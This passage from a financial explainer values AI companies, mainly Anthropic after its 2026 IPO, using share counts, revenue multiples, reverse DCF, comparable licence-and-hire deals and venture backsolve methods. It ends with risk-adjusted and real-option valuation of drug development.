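| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | $1.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $1.4 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| During trading, 3 December | $118.86 | $1.6 trillion | $2.1 trillion |

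Leaving out nearly 5 billion promised shares ignores claims worth up to $400 billion at the IPO price, but counting them all in full overstates those claims. Someone with an option to buy a share at $20, when it trades at $80, has to pay the company $20 to use it. The company could buy back a quarter of a share with that money, so appraisers often count such an option as three-quarters of a share. Employees usually have to work more years before they own their restricted shares, so counting them all today reduces current owners' stakes for work that nobody has done yet.

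The choice of share count makes no difference to someone who holds a known number of shares, because 100 million shares were worth $8.3 billion at the IPO price either way. It matters when a contract or court order gives only a percentage, because at that price 1% of the outstanding shares was worth about $11 billion and 1% of the fully diluted shares about $15 billion. Venture investors usually quote fully diluted valuations, so May's $965 billion should probably be compared with the fully diluted value at the IPO price, $1.5 trillion.

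No one can gain control of Anthropic by buying ordinary shares in the IPO or afterward. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company owned by the founders that holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. A trust of financially disinterested people generally elects most of the directors. The market price is therefore the price of a minority holding, and an appraiser has little reason to add a control premium. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, which probably need little discount because they generally convert to voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

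The price has swung widely since the first day. The shares fell more than 10% on the second day and dropped below $83 on 24 November (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). They recovered to $106.45 by the end of the month (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). On 4 December they touched a record $124.17, but 17 minutes after the market opened they were down to $114.44 (钛媒体, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

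Since 19 November an appraiser has been able to look up the market price on the valuation date, but the valuation now depends heavily on which date is chosen. Ten million shares were worth $739 million at the November low and $1.19 billion on 3 December, less than two weeks later. Analysts' price targets didn't narrow the range much. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports targets of $135 from Canaccord and $150 from the investment bank Needham. Needham's target was twice the price some shareholders accepted the following week.

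### Pricing revenue that was two years away

Bankers and investors mainly used multiples of forecast revenue to price the IPO, according to Wang's sources. Anthropic projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, compared with $4.6 billion in 2025.

The multiples compare revenue with enterprise value, which is the value of a company's shares plus its debts minus its cash. This is roughly what the business itself costs, since a buyer takes on the debts and gets the cash. Revenue multiples are normal for fast-growing companies, but using revenue from two years ahead is less common. Wang's sources attributed the choice to Anthropic's fast growth and its heavy spending on computing, which makes current profits a poor guide to later ones. There were recent precedents in Cerebras, a chip company whose backers had cited 2028 revenue before its IPO, and SpaceX, whose projections ran to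 2029.

Suppose an investor expects Anthropic to sell for 12 times its yearly revenue at the end of 2028. With revenue of $195 billion, the company would then be worth $2.34 trillion, or about $1.87 trillion today if the investor wants a 12% annual return over two years. If revenue were a third lower, at $130 billion, growth would look slower too, and buyers might pay only 8 times revenue. The value today would then be about $830 billion, or 56% less. A forecast for a more distant year also leaves more room for error. If revenue is multiplied each year by only four-fifths of the expected factor, it is 20% below the forecast after one year and 36% below after two.

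The forecast also came from the company selling the shares. Buyers knew this and could discount the forecast, but they had no independent figure for 2028 to use instead.

For comparison, bankers looked at the software company Palantir, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and SpaceX. Palantir traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue and the other two at 41.6 times. The multiple and the revenue have to refer to the same year, so an appraiser can't apply these multiples to 2028 revenue of $195 billion, which would give $8.1 trillion at 41.6 times. In June, the PitchBook analysis *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026) estimated Anthropic's 2026 revenue at $35 billion to $44 billion. That gives $1.5 trillion to $1.8 trillion at 41.6 times, and $1.9 trillion to $2.3 trillion at Palantir's multiple. So the $2 trillion that people discussed in August was about what the comparisons implied.

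The comparisons are weak evidence, though. Palantir and Cloudflare don't train frontier models, and SpaceX, which does so through xAI, also launches rockets. SpaceX's share price also rested on forecasts that reached even further into the future than Anthropic's. If investors were too optimistic about SpaceX, an appraiser who applies its multiple to Anthropic builds the same optimism into Anthropic's valuation. The two companies' finances are also linked, because Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029.

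At $83 a share, buyers paid about 7.7 times forecast 2028 revenue on a fully diluted share count. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash before the IPO, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The share sales brought in nearly $120 billion more. Subtracting this cash values the business at about $1.24 trillion, or 6.4 times forecast 2028 revenue, before adding debts.

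Some of those debts are hard to classify. One financing vehicle, which bought chips from Google and leases them to Anthropic, carries about $35 billion of debt, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of this. An appraiser can defensibly count Anthropic's lease payments as a running cost or the lease as a debt, but not both.

### What $1.5 trillion requires

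An appraiser can also run a DCF backwards, starting from the price and solving for the profit that would justify it. Investors who pay $1.5 trillion and want 12% a year for eight years need Anthropic to be worth 1.5 × 1.12⁸, or about $3.7 trillion, in 2034, assuming it pays no dividends before then. If shares then sell for 25 times earnings, it must earn about $149 billion a year in profit.

The answer depends on the required return and even more on the final multiple:

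| Required yearly return | At 15 times earnings | At 25 times earnings | At 35 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $214 billion | $129 billion | $92 billion |
| 12% | $248 billion | $149 billion | $106 billion |
| 15% | $306 billion | $184 billion | $131 billion |

These figures leave out future dilution. The $1.5 trillion counts the shares already promised to staff, but Anthropic will presumably keep paying people in shares. If that adds 2% a year to the share count, there will be 17% more shares after eight years, and the required profit rises from $149 billion to $174 billion.

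The required profit is also an average over all possible futures, because a 12% return includes no allowance for outright failure. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of earning nothing in 2034, its profit in the other 60% of futures has to average about $248 billion. Raising the discount rate to account for the same risk would count it twice.

To make $149 billion of profit, Anthropic would need $446 billion of revenue if it kept a third of revenue as profit, or $743 billion if it kept a fifth. Its run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, so it would have to grow by 24% a year in the first case and 32% in the second. Both rates are modest compared with the company's growth so far, but it would have to sustain them for eight years.

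Competition for customers could be the tighter limit. In the smaller of the two AI markets that Aswath Damodaran described, companies together make $600 billion in gross profit a year, and Anthropic would need a quarter of that as net profit. In his best case, it would need less than 4% of the market's gross profit.

Rolfes did a similar calculation for the $965 billion price in June, and concluded that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. Free cash flow is the money left after operating costs, taxes and investment. Rolfes also required a 12% annual return, but assumed that growth would drop to 3% after 2030, which makes the terminal value about 11.4 times the 2030 cash flow. Discounted over four and a half years, the terminal value and the 2030 cash flow are together worth about 7.5 times that cash flow today, and $965 billion divided by 7.5 is $129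 billion.

By the same formula, a price of $1.5 trillion requires about $200 billion in 2030, which is a third more than the $149 billion calculated above and four years sooner. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about growth after the forecast ends. Paying 25 times earnings in 2034 assumes that the company will still be growing quickly then, while Rolfes's formula treats it as mature from 2031.

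### How much of the revenue becomes profit

Rolfes also built three scenarios around gross margin:

| Scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Share of revenue left as free cash | Value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Below 35% | $150–200 billion | 15–20% | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | 30–35% | $550–875 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | 40–45% | $1,150–1,650 billion |

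Even the base case is worth less than investors paid in May. Justifying that price would take similar margins but at least $345 billion of revenue.

Value falls by 70% to 81% in the bear case because margins are thinner and revenue is less than half of what the May price required. If revenue stayed on the required path and only the share of revenue left as cash fell to the bear case's level, value would drop by a little under half. Lower revenue accounts for the rest. The two may well go together, since a price war would hurt both, but attributing the whole fall to gross margin, as is often done, overstates the effect of thin margins.

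Some evidence on margins was available by June. Anthropic spent 71 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and projected 56 cents for the second, which implies gross margins of about 29% and 44%. Rolfes warned that part of the improvement came from a temporary discount on the SpaceX contract. The discount ended in July.

The IPO price was in the upper half of Rolfes's bull range, and by 3 December the fully diluted value was well above it. Run-rate revenue had risen from $47 billion in May to $81 billion, with $10 billion of that increase in October alone. The June model was therefore badly out of date, so these prices don't show that buyers were irrational.

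*Moat or Mirage?* (Brightman, 2026), from the investment firm Research Affiliates, starts from current revenue instead. Dividing a revenue multiple by the profit margin gives an earnings multiple. In May, investors valued the leading labs at 20 to 35 times run-rate revenue. That is 61 to 106 times earnings if a third of revenue becomes profit after tax, a margin Brightman calls extremely generous. At $83 a share, Anthropic was valued at about 18.5 times its October run-rate revenue, or 56 times earnings at a margin of a third and 93 times at a margin of a fifth.

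Buyers can do well at multiples this high, but only if the company achieves the expected growth without losing its margins. Brightman sees pressure on margins from competitors, suppliers and governments. Cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what labs can charge for easier work. Nvidia, with a gross margin near 75%, could raise the price of the chips the labs depend on, though the largest labs are big enough customers to bargain. Governments could restrict a lab's models, or help the lab by restricting open-weight ones.

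Much of the disagreement is about how to treat the cost of training. Suppose a lab with $100 billion of revenue spends $50 billion on serving customers and $30 billion on developing its next model. If it could one day stop developing models and keep its customers, its mature profit before tax would be $50 billion, and at 25 times profit it would be worth $1.25 trillion. If it has to replace its model every year to keep them, its profit is $20 billion and the same multiple makes it worth $500 billion. Brightman argues for the second view, since flagship models routinely become obsolete within 12 months.

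Optimists answer that companies build their software tools, security checks and working habits around one supplier, which makes switching expensive. Rolfes thinks a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but that switching costs last longer. Rolfes credited Anthropic with 54% of the market for AI coding in large companies and more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year. Brightman accepts that this could make the labs' valuations fair or even low, but points out that companies are also adopting software that sends each task to whichever lab is cheapest. Brightman declines to say whether the labs are in a bubble, because the data are too poor.

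Sceptics can also question the revenue figure. Anthropic counts all that customers pay for its models through cloud resellers such as Amazon, including the resellers' share. Amazon and Google, which are also shareholders, may account for 15% to 30% of revenue. Rolfes estimated that without the resellers' share and the revenue from Amazon and Google, the $47 billion run rate in May could have been $25 billion to $35 billion. Investors in that round would then have paid 28 to 39 times revenue instead of 20.5. An appraiser comparing Anthropic with a lab that excludes the resellers' share would first have to adjust one lab's revenue.

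Anthropic's draft prospectus in October listed computing contracts worth at least $518 billion over a decade, AsiaOne reported, and by November the total had reached nearly $900 billion. Spread over ten years, the larger sum would be about $90 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current run-rate revenue. The company spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The contracts make sense if revenue grows as forecast, but they would make a year of disappointing revenue very expensive.

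Anthropic can end some of its contracts early. The SpaceX agreement costs about $44 billion from July 2026 to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Leaving would cost Anthropic about $4 billion in payments during the notice period, plus an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion to move its work elsewhere. The agreement is therefore closer to an option on computing power than to a $44 billion debt. But SpaceX can also leave on the same terms, and might do so just when computing power is scarce.

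### Why a rising price produced an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of well under $20 billion. Its operating loss was only $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). Convertible notes accounted for $72.4 billion of the net loss, and other non-operating items for about $7.6 billion.

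A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. If an investor lends a start-up $1 billion through a note that converts into 10 million shares, the note is worth about $1 billion when the shares are worth $100 each, and $2.5 billion if they rise to $250. A start-up that carries its notes at fair value then has to report a debt of $2.5 billion and book the $1.5 billion increase as a loss, even though it has paid no money. If the shares fell back to $100, it would book a gain of $1.5 billion.

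Anthropic took a similar charge as its price rose in 2026, and another in 2025 that made up most of a net loss of $42 billion. Its investors record a gain when the price rises. Amazon, which put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 according to capefearadvisors' reading of its filings, is one of them.

The charge took no cash, but it reflected a real cost to the other shareholders. The lenders get shares worth far more than the money they lent, which leaves everyone else with a smaller part of the company. An appraiser who includes the lenders' shares in the share count has already allowed for this cost, and subtracting the $72.4 billion from the company's value as well would count it twice. Mowshowitz points out that the notes had in effect already converted by the time of the prospectus. Once they are ordinary shares, Anthropic no longer has to revalue them.

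Under US accounting rules, a company normally measures the cost of shares given to staff once, at their fair value on the day it grants them, and spreads that cost over the years employees must work to earn them. An engineer who receives 10,000 restricted shares worth $20 each costs the company $200,000, even if the shares are worth $100 each when the engineer can sell them. A private company has to estimate the $20 value without a market price, and a low estimate increases the profits it later reports.

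The cost of paying staff in shares can determine whether a lab growing this fast reports a profit. Anthropic's projected operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter excluded that cost, which Rolfes estimated at $500 million to $1.5 billion a quarter.

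## What buyers have paid for AI research teams and licences

Anthropic's shares now have a market price, but research teams, licences to use a lab's models and most other AI labs' shares don't. To value these, an appraiser usually starts from what buyers have paid for something similar. The closest examples are deals in which a large company licensed a start-up's technology and hired many of its staff.

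### Choosing past sales and adjusting them

An appraiser using the comparable-transaction method adjusts each past price for differences from the asset in dispute, such as the sale date, the rights sold and any benefits specific to the buyer.

Few AI deals are the recent sales between unrelated parties that valuers usually prefer as evidence. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026) reports that SpaceX bought xAI, a whole frontier lab, in February 2026 at $250 billion, a month after investors had valued it at $230 billion. But Elon Musk controlled both companies, and SpaceX paid in its own shares, which had no market price yet, so the $250 billion figure is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid in cash.

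The corrections to a deal's price can be larger than the amount left after them. Suppose a buyer paid $2 billion for a licence and 40 staff, of which $600 million was pay for the staff's future work and $400 million reflected savings that only this buyer could make. That leaves $1 billion for the technology, or $1.3 billion if prices for similar labs have since risen by 30%. This would still be too low for an appraiser valuing full ownership of the technology, because the buyer got only a licence.

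Market value shouldn't include savings that only one buyer can make, often called synergies, and some courts also exclude them when they set a fair value. When Hewlett-Packard bought the network equipment maker Aruba for $24.67 a share, some shareholders asked Delaware's courts to set a fair value for their shares. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court awarded them $19.10 a share, the deal price minus the estimated synergies.

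US federal judges can exclude an expert's valuation if it lacks sufficient facts or a reliable method. In patent cases, an expert who relies on earlier licences has to show that those licences covered comparable technology and were agreed in comparable economic circumstances. In *LaserDynamics v. Quanta* (2012), an appeals court rejected a $6 million licence as evidence because the pressure of an approaching trial had influenced its price. A lab that sells because it can't pay for its next training run raises a similar problem, since fair market value assumes that neither buyer nor seller is forced to trade.

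### Buying a licence and hiring the staff

In a licence-and-hire deal, the start-up typically passes the fee on to its shareholders and survives as a smaller company. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025) calls such deals reverse acquihires and notes that they avoid the antitrust scrutiny that often comes with a takeover. A buyer may pay extra to avoid that scrutiny.

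The table also includes Meta's purchase of a large minority stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data. Most of the figures come from press reports based on unnamed sources, and the headcounts are approximate.

| Deal | Price | What the buyer got | Who received the money | Price per person hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Licence and most of about 70 staff | Investors, some at 1.5 times their investment | About $10 million |
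| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Licence and about 30 staff | Mostly existing shareholders | About $90 million |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49% of the company; its chief executive and a few staff | Shareholders, who also kept a stake | Not meaningful |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Licence and about 40 staff | Half to investors, half to the people hired | About $60 million |
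| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | Licence and about 90% of staff | Most shareholders and staff | $44 million if Groq had 500 staff |

The price per person varies ninefold, but it is a poor way to compare deals. Google may have wanted one of Character.AI's founders far more than the other people it hired, and part of each fee paid for technology. At Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, the whole fee comes to $60 million per hire, but only half of it went to the new hires, or $30 million each. Employees can also resign, so a buyer may not keep the team it paid for.

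The Inflection deal shows why an appraiser has to ask who received the money. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025) reports that Inflection used the fee to pay some investors 1.5 times what they had put in. Inflection had raised $1.5 billion, according to GeekWire, so paying every investor at that rate would have cost $2.25 billion. The $650 million fee could have covered that rate on at most $433 million of investment.

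Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, is a looser comparison for a research lab. Its shareholders were to receive about 85% of their money at once, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of that year, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Discounting the later payments at 12% lowers the deal's value only from $20 billion to $19.8 billion. The treatment of staff matters more, because employees who moved to Nvidia generally got Nvidia shares in place of Groq shares they hadn't yet earned, and they have to keep working to receive them. An appraiser should count at least part of the value of those Nvidia shares as wages.

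Investors had valued Groq at nearly $7 billion in its last funding round, in autumn 2025. Nvidia paid almost three times that, while Microsoft paid about a sixth of the $4 billion at which investors had valued Inflection in 2023. An appraiser who applied Nvidia's ratio to a third lab's latest valuation would get a figure about 18 times as high as one who applied Microsoft's.

The rule against hindsight also means that someone valuing Groq's shares as of 1 December 2025 could not simply use the $20 billion that Nvidia agreed to pay three weeks later.

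### Labs that investors priced before they had a product

Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, raised $1 billion in its first round, according to Fortune (2025). A $2 billion round in April 2025 valued it at $32 billion. Its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever took over. The lab still had no revenue in early 2026, according to Rolfes, so a revenue multiple can't be used to compare it with other companies.

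Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised close to $2 billion in June 2025 at a valuation of $10 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). It released its first AI model in July 2026 (Ghaffary, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, 2026). By September it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $40 billion or more.

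Those talks were weak evidence of value, because until investors pay, $40 billion is closer to an asking price than to a transaction price. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first put the round at a minimum of $1 billion, then at $5 billion to $6 billion. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, the details came from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an existing shareholder that had briefed its own investors. Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, reported that in November the lab was still preparing the round and a third of its team had left, some of them for Meta.

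Newer labs' valuations have risen as quickly. Flapping Airplanes, which tries to train AI with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation in October 2026. Its valuation had quadrupled since January, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026).

GeekWire lists twelve labs with little or nothing on sale and a combined valuation of about $127 billion. If eleven of them fail, the twelfth has to reach about $1.3 trillion for the group to return ten times its present value. Nvidia has invested in nine of the twelve, so their valuations are not twelve independent estimates of what such labs are worth.

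The prices may also depend on one another. Damodaran (2016) argues that venture capitalists price companies rather than value them. If investors set a lab's price from what others paid for similar labs, an appraiser who averages a dozen rounds may be counting the same early guess a dozen times.

### Why a headline valuation is usually too high

A company's post-money valuation is based on the price of its newest shares, which usually carry rights that its other shares lack. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which let them take their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything if the company is sold or wound up. They can instead convert to ordinary shares and share in the gains if the company does well.

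The payments company Square sold preferred shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. Multiplying that price by all 388 million shares gave a valuation of $6 billion. When Square listed 13 months later, its shares sold for $9. Square had promised the investors in the 2014 round at least $18.56 a share, so it gave them extra shares worth $93 million. Founders and employees had no such promise. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) allows for these terms and estimates that the company was worth $2.2 billion at the time of the 2014 round.

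### Working back to the value of an ordinary share

Appraisers make this correction with the backsolve method. They assume the new investors paid a fair price for their own shares, then work out what the whole company must be worth for that price to be fair.

Suppose investors pay $100 million for 10 million preferred shares in a company with 90 million ordinary shares. At $10 a share, the headline valuation is $1 billion. When the company is sold, the investors can take either their $100 million back or 10% of the sale price. For simplicity, assume that the company will end up worth either 2.8 times or one tenth of its value today, V, and that the interest rate is zero.

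The appraiser gives the two outcomes weights that make their average equal V, which are one-third for the good outcome and two-thirds for the bad one. These weights aren't forecasts. They give the same price as copying the payoff with other assets, as in the earlier example of a product launch. In the good outcome, the investors convert and receive 10% of 2.8V, or 0.28V. In the bad one, the company is worth less than $100 million, so they take all of it, or 0.1V. They paid $100 million, so

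(1/3 × 0.28V) + (2/3 × 0.1V) = $100 million

and V is $625 million. Subtracting the investors' $100 million leaves $525 million for the ordinary shares, or $5.83 each. Someone who valued them at $10 would be 71% too high.

In practice appraisers allow for a full range of outcomes and use the Black-Scholes formula, the standard way to price an option. If C(K) is the price of an option to buy the whole company for K, the preferred shares are worth

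V − C($100 million) + 0.1 × C($1 billion)

The first two terms are the value of receiving everything up to $100 million. The last term is the value of receiving 10% of anything above $1 billion, the level above which holders gain by converting. With a volatility of 90%, four years until the sale and an interest rate of 2.5%, the preferred shares are worth $100 million if V is $608 million. The ordinary shares are then worth $5.64 each.

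At 50% volatility, V falls to about $540 million and an ordinary share to about $4.90. Companies can gain by choosing a low volatility when they value staff options for tax, because a low share value reduces the tax. Gornall and Strebulaev note that Square used 44% to 47%.

The chance of a stock market listing also affects a company's value. In most listings, preferred shares convert automatically into common shares and lose their protection, so a company that is sure to list soon, on terms that treat all shares alike, may be worth close to its headline valuation. Both worked examples assume a sale instead.

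### How large the error is across companies

Gornall and Strebulaev applied a model of this kind to 135 US companies that venture investors had valued at more than $1 billion. Lawyers and law students extracted the rights of each class of shares from the companies' state-filed charters. The model allowed for both listings and sales, and used the 90% volatility, average wait of four years and 2.5% interest rate from the example above.

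In the final version of the study, headline valuations averaged 48% above the model's values, and ordinary shares were 56% overvalued. Using the model's values, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion (Gornall and Strebulaev).

The size of the error depends on what the investors negotiated. The 2017 version shows this for a typical company with a headline valuation of $1 billion:

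| Terms of the latest round | Headline above model value | Model value |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million invested, standard terms | 30% | $771 million |
| Same, but paid before earlier investors | 36% | $735 million |
| Same as the first row, with money back guaranteed in a listing | 56% | $641 million |
| Same as the first row, with double the money back in a sale | 94% | $515 million |
| $400 million invested, standard terms | 14% | $877 million |

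Generous terms can hide a fall in value. In 2008, after failed rocket launches, SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back if someone bought the company. Its headline valuation rose by 36%, but its value as estimated by the model fell by 67%.

These protections can be valuable even if investors never use them, as insurance is. Gornall and Strebulaev acknowledge that investors have seldom used them. One possible reason is that the most successful companies list, and everyone's shares then convert to ordinary shares. Their result depends on how companies exit. If the choice between a listing and a sale always favoured ordinary shareholders, the median overvaluation would fall from 37% to 23%.

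*Do Investors Overvalue Startups?* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023) examines mutual funds, which publish the values of their start-up holdings. The funds valued their older, less protected shares 43% above the model's values, close to the price of the newest shares. Those valuations would make sense if a listing were nearly certain, but only 45% of the start-ups had listed within five years of a fund's first investment, and about 40% were still private. The study uses a similar option model, so it isn't an independent check on the model.

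Later exits provide a more independent check. Among the 44 companies in Gornall and Strebulaev's sample that had listed, been bought or failed by August 2017, the worst-performing fifth had been overvalued by 79% on average, and the best-performing fifth by 43%. The sample is small, but the gap is what we would expect if struggling companies offered investors better terms to keep their headline valuations up.

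*Time Enough for Counting* is more favourable about highly valued start-ups. It follows 32 that were worth at least $1 billion by January 2014. Of these, 26 had since listed, been sold or entered insolvency, and the group had produced large gains for founders, employees and investors. This is consistent with the overvaluation finding, since an early employee can get rich from a company whose last funding round overstated its value.

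An appraiser valuing ordinary shares in a lab should therefore read the lab's charter before using the price from its last funding round. Applying the average correction of 48% is not enough, because the corrections for individual companies in the 2017 version ranged from 5% to 250%.

### When the investor is also a supplier

The backsolve method assumes that investors paid only for their shares. In February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, according to Rolfes. Both companies sell computing power or chips to AI labs. Nvidia would also provide about half of the Thinking Machines round.

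Suppose a chipmaker with a 75% gross margin invests $3 billion in a lab, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker earns $2.25 billion in gross profit. If the lab would otherwise have bought nothing from it, the chipmaker breaks even when its shares in the lab are worth $750 million, a quarter of what it paid. If the lab would have bought half of the chips anyway, the shares must be worth $1.875 billion for the chipmaker to break even.

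This doesn't prove that the supplier overpaid, especially if an independent investor invests cash on the same terms. Accel, a venture firm that doesn't sell chips, was in talks to lead the Thinking Machines round.

Valuations also need correcting when investors pay partly in computing credit. If investors receive 10% of a lab for $4 billion in cash and $6 billion in cloud credit, the headline valuation is $100 billion. But if the lab could buy the same computing elsewhere for 70% of the list price, the credit is worth $4.2 billion and the investors paid $8.2 billion. The corrected valuation is $82 billion, and it would be lower if some of the credit expired unused.

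### Failures that leave no price

Labs that run out of money often leave no sale price, so the available prices overrepresent labs that attracted buyers. Commercial databases add to this bias because they generally don't record when a start-up fails and may list it as active long afterwards. Gornall and Strebulaev found 10,523 companies in one database that had raised at least four rounds of venture money, and only 4,649 of them had a reported exit.

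Suppose ten labs start in the same year. One sells for $20 billion, one sells for $650 million, and eight close without a sale. The average recorded price is about $10.3 billion, but the average lab was worth about $2.1 billion. Finding more sales won't correct this, so the appraiser has to trace every lab founded in a given period, including those that nobody bought.

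## Agouron and Amazon: real options tested on two young companies

Drug companies leave a much better record of their failures than AI labs do. A 2007 US law required them to register their clinical trials, so researchers can count both the drugs that reached the market and those that didn't. With those counts, an appraiser can price a company that has nothing to sell yet. Two articles from 2000 tested how well forecasts combined with real options could explain share prices. One valued Agouron Pharmaceuticals, which was developing an HIV drug, and the other valued Amazon, which was still losing money.

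### Valuing a drug one stage at a time

A new drug normally has to get through three rounds of trials on people. Phase I tests safety and doses, usually on a few dozen volunteers. Phase II tests whether the drug works in patients, and Phase III tests this again on a larger scale, often on thousands. A regulator then reviews the results. The company pays for each stage only if the drug passed the one before, and the risk-adjusted net present value, or rNPV, takes this into account:

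rNPV = P₀C₀ + P₁C₁/(1 + r) + P₂C₂/(1 + r)² + …

C is the cash the company pays out or takes in each year, P is the chance, as seen today, that the drug gets that far, and r is the discount rate. *Putting a price on biotechnology* (Stewart, Allison and Johnson, 2001) is an early description of the method. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, says it is now the most popular method for biotechnology in its guide *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals* (2025).

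One source for the success rates is *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. Of the drugs in Phase I, 47.3% advanced to Phase II. In Phase II 28% advanced, and in Phase III 55% did. Regulators approved 91.8% of the drugs they reviewed. Together these rates give a drug entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of approval.

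The table applies these rates to a hypothetical drug that would be worth $2 billion on the day it is approved, using a discount rate of 10%.

| Step | Chance of getting this far | Cash | When | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 100% | −$10 million | Now | −$10.0 million |
| Phase II | 47.3% | −$30 million | Year 2 | −$11.7 million |
| Phase III | 13.2% | −$120 million | Year 4 | −$10.9 million |
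| Regulator's review | 7.3% | −$5 million | Year 7 | −$0.2 million |
| Approved drug | 6.7% | +$2,000 million | Year 8 | +$62.4 million |
| Total | | | | +$29.6 million |

The drug is worth $101 million once it passes Phase I, $568 million after Phase II and about $1.7 billion after Phase III.

The discount rate depends on who owns the drug. WIPO puts large drug companies' cost of capital at 7% to 9%, and notes that small companies may pay far more. At 8% the hypothetical drug is worth $38 million, and at 15% it is worth $14 million. An appraiser estimating fair market value needs the rate likely buyers would use rather than the owner's.

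The success rate also depends on what researchers count. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found an average of 14.3% across 18 large companies, ranging from 8% to 23%. They counted each active ingredient once, whereas Chancellor counted it again for every disease a company tried it on. Conter and Ion (2025) found 8.3%, even though they started from the stage before human trials. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Clinical Success Rates for Drugs in the 21st Century*, found that the rate had fallen to about 5%. WIPO's worked example, a cystic fibrosis drug with an rNPV of $70 million, assumes a 17% chance of approval.

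Success rates change over time too. In Chancellor's data, Phase I success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for early signs that a drug works and drop weak candidates sooner. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a Phase I rate of 75% for programmes at small companies that used AI, though from a small group of drugs. These programmes did no better in Phase II than those at similar companies. Using 75% in the table and leaving the later rates unchanged raises the invented drug's value from $30 million to $53 million.

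### Adding the right to stop

An rNPV already accounts for the company stopping when a trial fails. It leaves out the option to stop after a successful trial if the market has got worse, perhaps because a rival has launched a better drug. A binomial tree, in which an asset's value moves up or down at each step, can include that option.

Suppose a finished drug would be worth $360 million today, and each year this value either rises by half or falls by a third. After two years it will be $810 million, $360 million or $160 million. The company pays $30 million now for a first trial with a 50% chance of success, and $60 million in a year for a second with a 60% chance. If both succeed, it can launch the drug in year two for $200 million. The interest rate is 5%.

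If the company commits to going ahead whenever the trials succeed, it has a 30% chance of getting the drug, and that chance is worth $108 million today. The present value of the expected costs is $54 million for the launch, $29 million for the second trial and $30 million for the first, so the project is worth minus $5.0 million.

The appraiser includes the right to stop by working backwards from the end of the tree. An upward move gets a weight of 46% and a downward move 54%. These weights are set so that the drug's value grows at the interest rate on average and, as in the backsolve method, they aren't forecasts.

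- In year two, launching gains $610 million in the best case and $160 million in the middle one. In the worst case it would lose $40 million, so the company doesn't launch.
- In year one, after a rise, the second trial is worth 60% × (46% × 610 + 54% × 160)/1.05, or $210 million. After paying for the trial, the company is $150 million ahead.
- In year one, after a fall, the second trial is worth 60% × (46% × 160)/1.05, or $42 million. It costs $60 million, so the company stops even if the first trial succeeded.
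- Today, the project is worth 50% × 46% × 150/1.05, or $32.8 million, minus $30 million for the first trial.

That leaves $2.8 million. The right to stop adds $7.8 million, enough to make the project worth starting. But if the drug's value could rise by only a fifth or fall by only a sixth each year, the company would never want to stop after a successful trial, so the right would add nothing.

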